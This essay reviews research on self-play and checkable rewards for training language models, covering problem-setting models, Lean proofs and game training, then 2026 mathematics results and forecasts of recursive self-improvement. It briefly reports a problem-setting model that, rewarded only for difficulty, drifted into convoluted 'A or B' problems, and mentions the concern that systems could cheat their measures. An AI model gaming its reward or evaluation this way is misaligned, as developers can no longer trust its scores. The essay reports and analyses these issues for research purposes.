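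In chess, self-play produces new positions and well-matched opponents without outside help. Lean checks proofs, but it doesn't supply problems or opponents, and it can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues took 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, then discarded about a third because translation errors seemed to have made them unprovable. Tests of computer programs are even less complete than Lean's rules, since they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

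### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the missing opponent with a problem-setter. A single language model plays both roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the correct output. As the solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. If the solver succeeds in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

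$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Trivial and impossible problems earn nothing, and problems that the solver rarely gets right earn the most.

The researchers supplied only one trivial program to start the self-play. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and could already program because of its earlier training. Self-play raised its average score on three programming tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the self-play included no mathematics problems as such.

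Zhao and colleagues compare this 15.2-point gain in mathematics with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on programming problems collected by people. The comparison is a little unfair, because four of the six started from a version that already scored 37.0% and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same model as the self-play system and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than self-play. However, some models trained directly on mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics than the self-play system, with the best reaching 45.8%.

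*R-Diverse* (2026) notes that self-play for language models often stops working after early gains. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests this happens because nothing external constrains the questions a model invents in ordinary language or verifies that they are hard, whereas the rules of a board game constrain both players.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that strictly filtering the invented problems used for training was enough to keep training stable. This held for every reward they tried, including one based only on the consistency of the solver's own answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. The filter plays the role of the rules in chess, which keep illegal positions out of the training data.

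Bailey and colleagues studied much longer runs. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs and gave it the 3,323 problems left after their screening. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model generated a simpler related problem, and a second copy attempted both. When the first copy was rewarded only for difficulty, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and many were long and convoluted and did little to improve the second copy. Adding a third copy to grade the generated problems for relevance and clarity prevented this. The researchers had refined the third copy's instructions by checking generated problems for flaws, so the method still relied partly on human judgment.

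Over 200 rounds, the small model made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. It solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four tries each, but the extra attempts and training mean that this comparison may overstate the gain in efficiency.

The experiment is better evidence of how far self-play can go. In fewer than 80 rounds, self-play passed the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no invented problems, was projected to stop improving. Above that level, we can't compare the two methods by a ratio of compute, because ordinary reinforcement learning is not projected to reach it. The same problem arises in comparing AlphaGo with the Go programs before it.

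Some fields outside games also have automatic ways to check a model's output. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model to turn written descriptions into optimization problems and uses a mathematical solver as the check. A solver can find the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of equations, but it can't confirm that the equations describe a real company's deliveries. Where no automatic check exists, another language model usually has to act as judge. The judge's competence then limits the reward, as the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out.

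### Does playing games improve reasoning?

Liu and colleagues trained language models on games and then tested them on other subjects. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. Its reward depended only on the result of the game. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores, in percent, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

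| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Game training probably taught the base models to use abilities they already had, more than it taught them new mathematics. Training on poker alone brought the smallest model to 43.4%, most of the way to its final score.

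The choice of opponent still mattered. Training against random moves brought no improvement. Against a fixed opponent, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues also looked for reasoning habits that appeared in both games and mathematics. Late in training, the model split problems into cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, as one would expect if it kept the habits that were useful.

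*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of games. After training on 100 game tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems, beating versions of the same model trained on mathematics and on code. Reasoning Gym includes many logic puzzles and small games, so it is closer to the training tasks than a mathematics competition is to poker.

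Results for chess are more mixed. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models, with a network already trained on chess grading each move they chose. This often worked better than a simple right-or-wrong reward, but every model levelled off far below expert strength. The paper suggests that the models had learned too little about chess in their earlier training, and that reinforcement learning alone may not make up for it. AlphaZero started with even less chess knowledge, but it could search before every move.

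A language model can also become good at a game without learning any reasoning that would transfer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play better than leading open reasoning models. When they first taught it to name the best move directly, its explanations after reinforcement learning were inconsistent with the moves it chose. When they first taught it sequences of moves instead, it played about as well and its explanations were consistent with its moves.

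*Stratagem* (2026) makes the related criticism that training on final results rewards a trick that works in only one game as much as a generally useful argument. Its method favors games in which the model's reasoning looks more general, and it reports substantial gains, especially in competition mathematics. *ChessArena* (2025) also found some improvement in mathematics and logic puzzles after chess training.

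Code doesn't improve everything either. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varied the material in a 10-trillion-token training collection. Adding standalone programs improved programming but worsened complex mathematical reasoning. Mixtures of code or mathematics with explanatory text helped more. These experiments varied the text a model learns to predict, so they don't contradict the gains from practicing on code problems. They suggest that the form of training matters as much as the subject.

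### The mathematics results of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) calls the conjecture arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof with internal Claude models. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

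In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof a day later. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward.

OpenAI also released 372 papers with less famous results in October. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for any of them, but expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find some eventually. One paper gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, but the improvement is too small for anyone to deploy soon.

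People still decide what to work on. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The computer scientist Mark Braverman wants mathematicians to keep that role. He argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that they should ask what they want to happen to mathematics, because asking only what will happen makes them spectators.

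The companies have published little about how they trained these systems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, OpenAI credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on checkable problems, or whether the models generated their own problems. A Lean certificate establishes that a proof is correct, but the model that found the proof may not have been trained with Lean.

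### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the same model's performance in mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capability index. It scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. That three-point gap is nearly as large as GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the overall index. OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

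This is weak evidence that checkable work improves faster. Most software benchmarks also use automatic tests, and a rival company's model did better on them, so the gap may reflect what each company chose to train for.

The tests can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems during training. Even when code works, a project's maintainers may reject it because it is hard to read or extend. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 to grade changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%.

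Office work is harder still to score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives models simulated projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files. It grades the results with checklists and Elo ratings. GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 Elo over GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against it. Astra's analysis improved, but its presentation got worse. A single reward for the whole project could hide this trade-off.

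In biology, laboratory tests reliably give a fairly clear result for each design, but they are too slow for a model to practice on millions of results in an afternoon. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and about 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests.

### Is AI research more like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the study of training data with Jerry Han, thinks it is. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

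The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that AI systems were starting to automate proof but had shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new idea such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can find that out by experiment.

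Patel also cites the testing organization METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the speedup was probably due to Anthropic's use of AI. This is direct evidence about AI research, though it concerns tasks where one would expect AI to help most.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague aims into measures a system can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, mainly loss on text the model has not seen. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a model that has read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and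 it turned out to work for many other tasks.

The Transformer is a good example, because a measure with a narrow purpose led researchers to a general method. Loss is less convincing because, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has warned, it misses the effects of later reinforcement learning. The test with old texts would be hard to cheat on but give no guidance until a model came close to passing it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote the Stockfish study of returns to research effort. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of a software-only explosion, meaning runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, at 10–20% within three years. Such an explosion might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that one will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who took the other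 side, puts the chance above 50%.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects faster progress on narrower tasks. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil has underestimated AI before, saying in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that AI had improved at mathematics faster than expected in the year and a half since an earlier discussion in November 2023.

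The mathematics results support Patel's claim that AI can do difficult work when there is a clear way to check the results. They are much weaker evidence on whether research can keep accelerating with fixed hardware, which Erdil doubts, because a model can check a proof with little compute, while testing a new training method may require training a large model.

### How much can a model learn from a pass or fail?

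Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning extracts little information per unit of compute. When a model learns to predict text, it gets feedback on every word. When it learns from a pass or fail, it gets one result for the whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, that result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one bit when $p$ is 50% and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. An attempt at a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of words, so the compute spent per bit can be enormous, and it grows as tasks get longer.

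One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from predicting web pages is unrelated to proving theorems, while a checked proof gives feedback on exactly the skill the developer wants.

Developers can also get more information from each attempt, for example by using a problem-setter to keep the solver's success rate away from zero. Bailey and colleagues reward the problem-setter most for problems that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, a rate at which each result still carries 0.54 bits of information. A judge that grades every step also provides more feedback, as the chess network did for Hwang and colleagues, but their models still levelled off.

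AlphaZero avoids much of the difficulty of learning only from final results, because its search also gives the network something to learn from at every position. Reasoning models that learn only from final answers have an automatic check on the outcome, as AlphaZero does, but they lack the feedback from search, which was its richest source. This is a reason to doubt that they will become more efficient as quickly as self-play programs did.

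### Have the efficiency rates spread too?

Even if a method lowers the compute needed in several fields, its rate of improvement carries over only if that compute keeps falling at a similar pace in each. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a company can now obtain enough compute to find one, but a single success doesn't show how fast the requirement fell. There appear to be no published halving times for language models that separate mathematics, programming and work that is hard to check.

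Test scores are a poor measure of compute savings because a one-point gain corresponds to different amounts of compute on different tests. Self-play in *Absolute Zero* added 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in programming. If doubling the compute normally added three points in mathematics and one in programming, each gain would be equivalent to about five doublings.

The experiment's results for models of different sizes allow a rough comparison:

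| Parameters | Programming before | Programming after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| 7 billion | 56.6% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 43.0% |

In programming, self-play improved performance about as much as doubling the model's size. It closed most of the gap between the smallest model and the middle-sized model without self-play, and it put the middle-sized model slightly ahead of the largest model without self-play. In mathematics, the smallest model with self-play outperformed the largest without it, so self-play helped more than a fourfold increase in size.

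The mathematics figures are poor evidence for such a striking difference between fields. Before self-play, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one, so something other than size was holding its score down. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for self-play.

Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency gain from reasoning models as a whole was as large as the gain from the Transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". Researchers could use its separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering to start measuring how fast efficiency improves in each field. They would also need to know how much compute each model used in training, and how many points extra compute adds to scores in each field. For work without a reliable score, they would first have to agree on what counts as the same level of performance.
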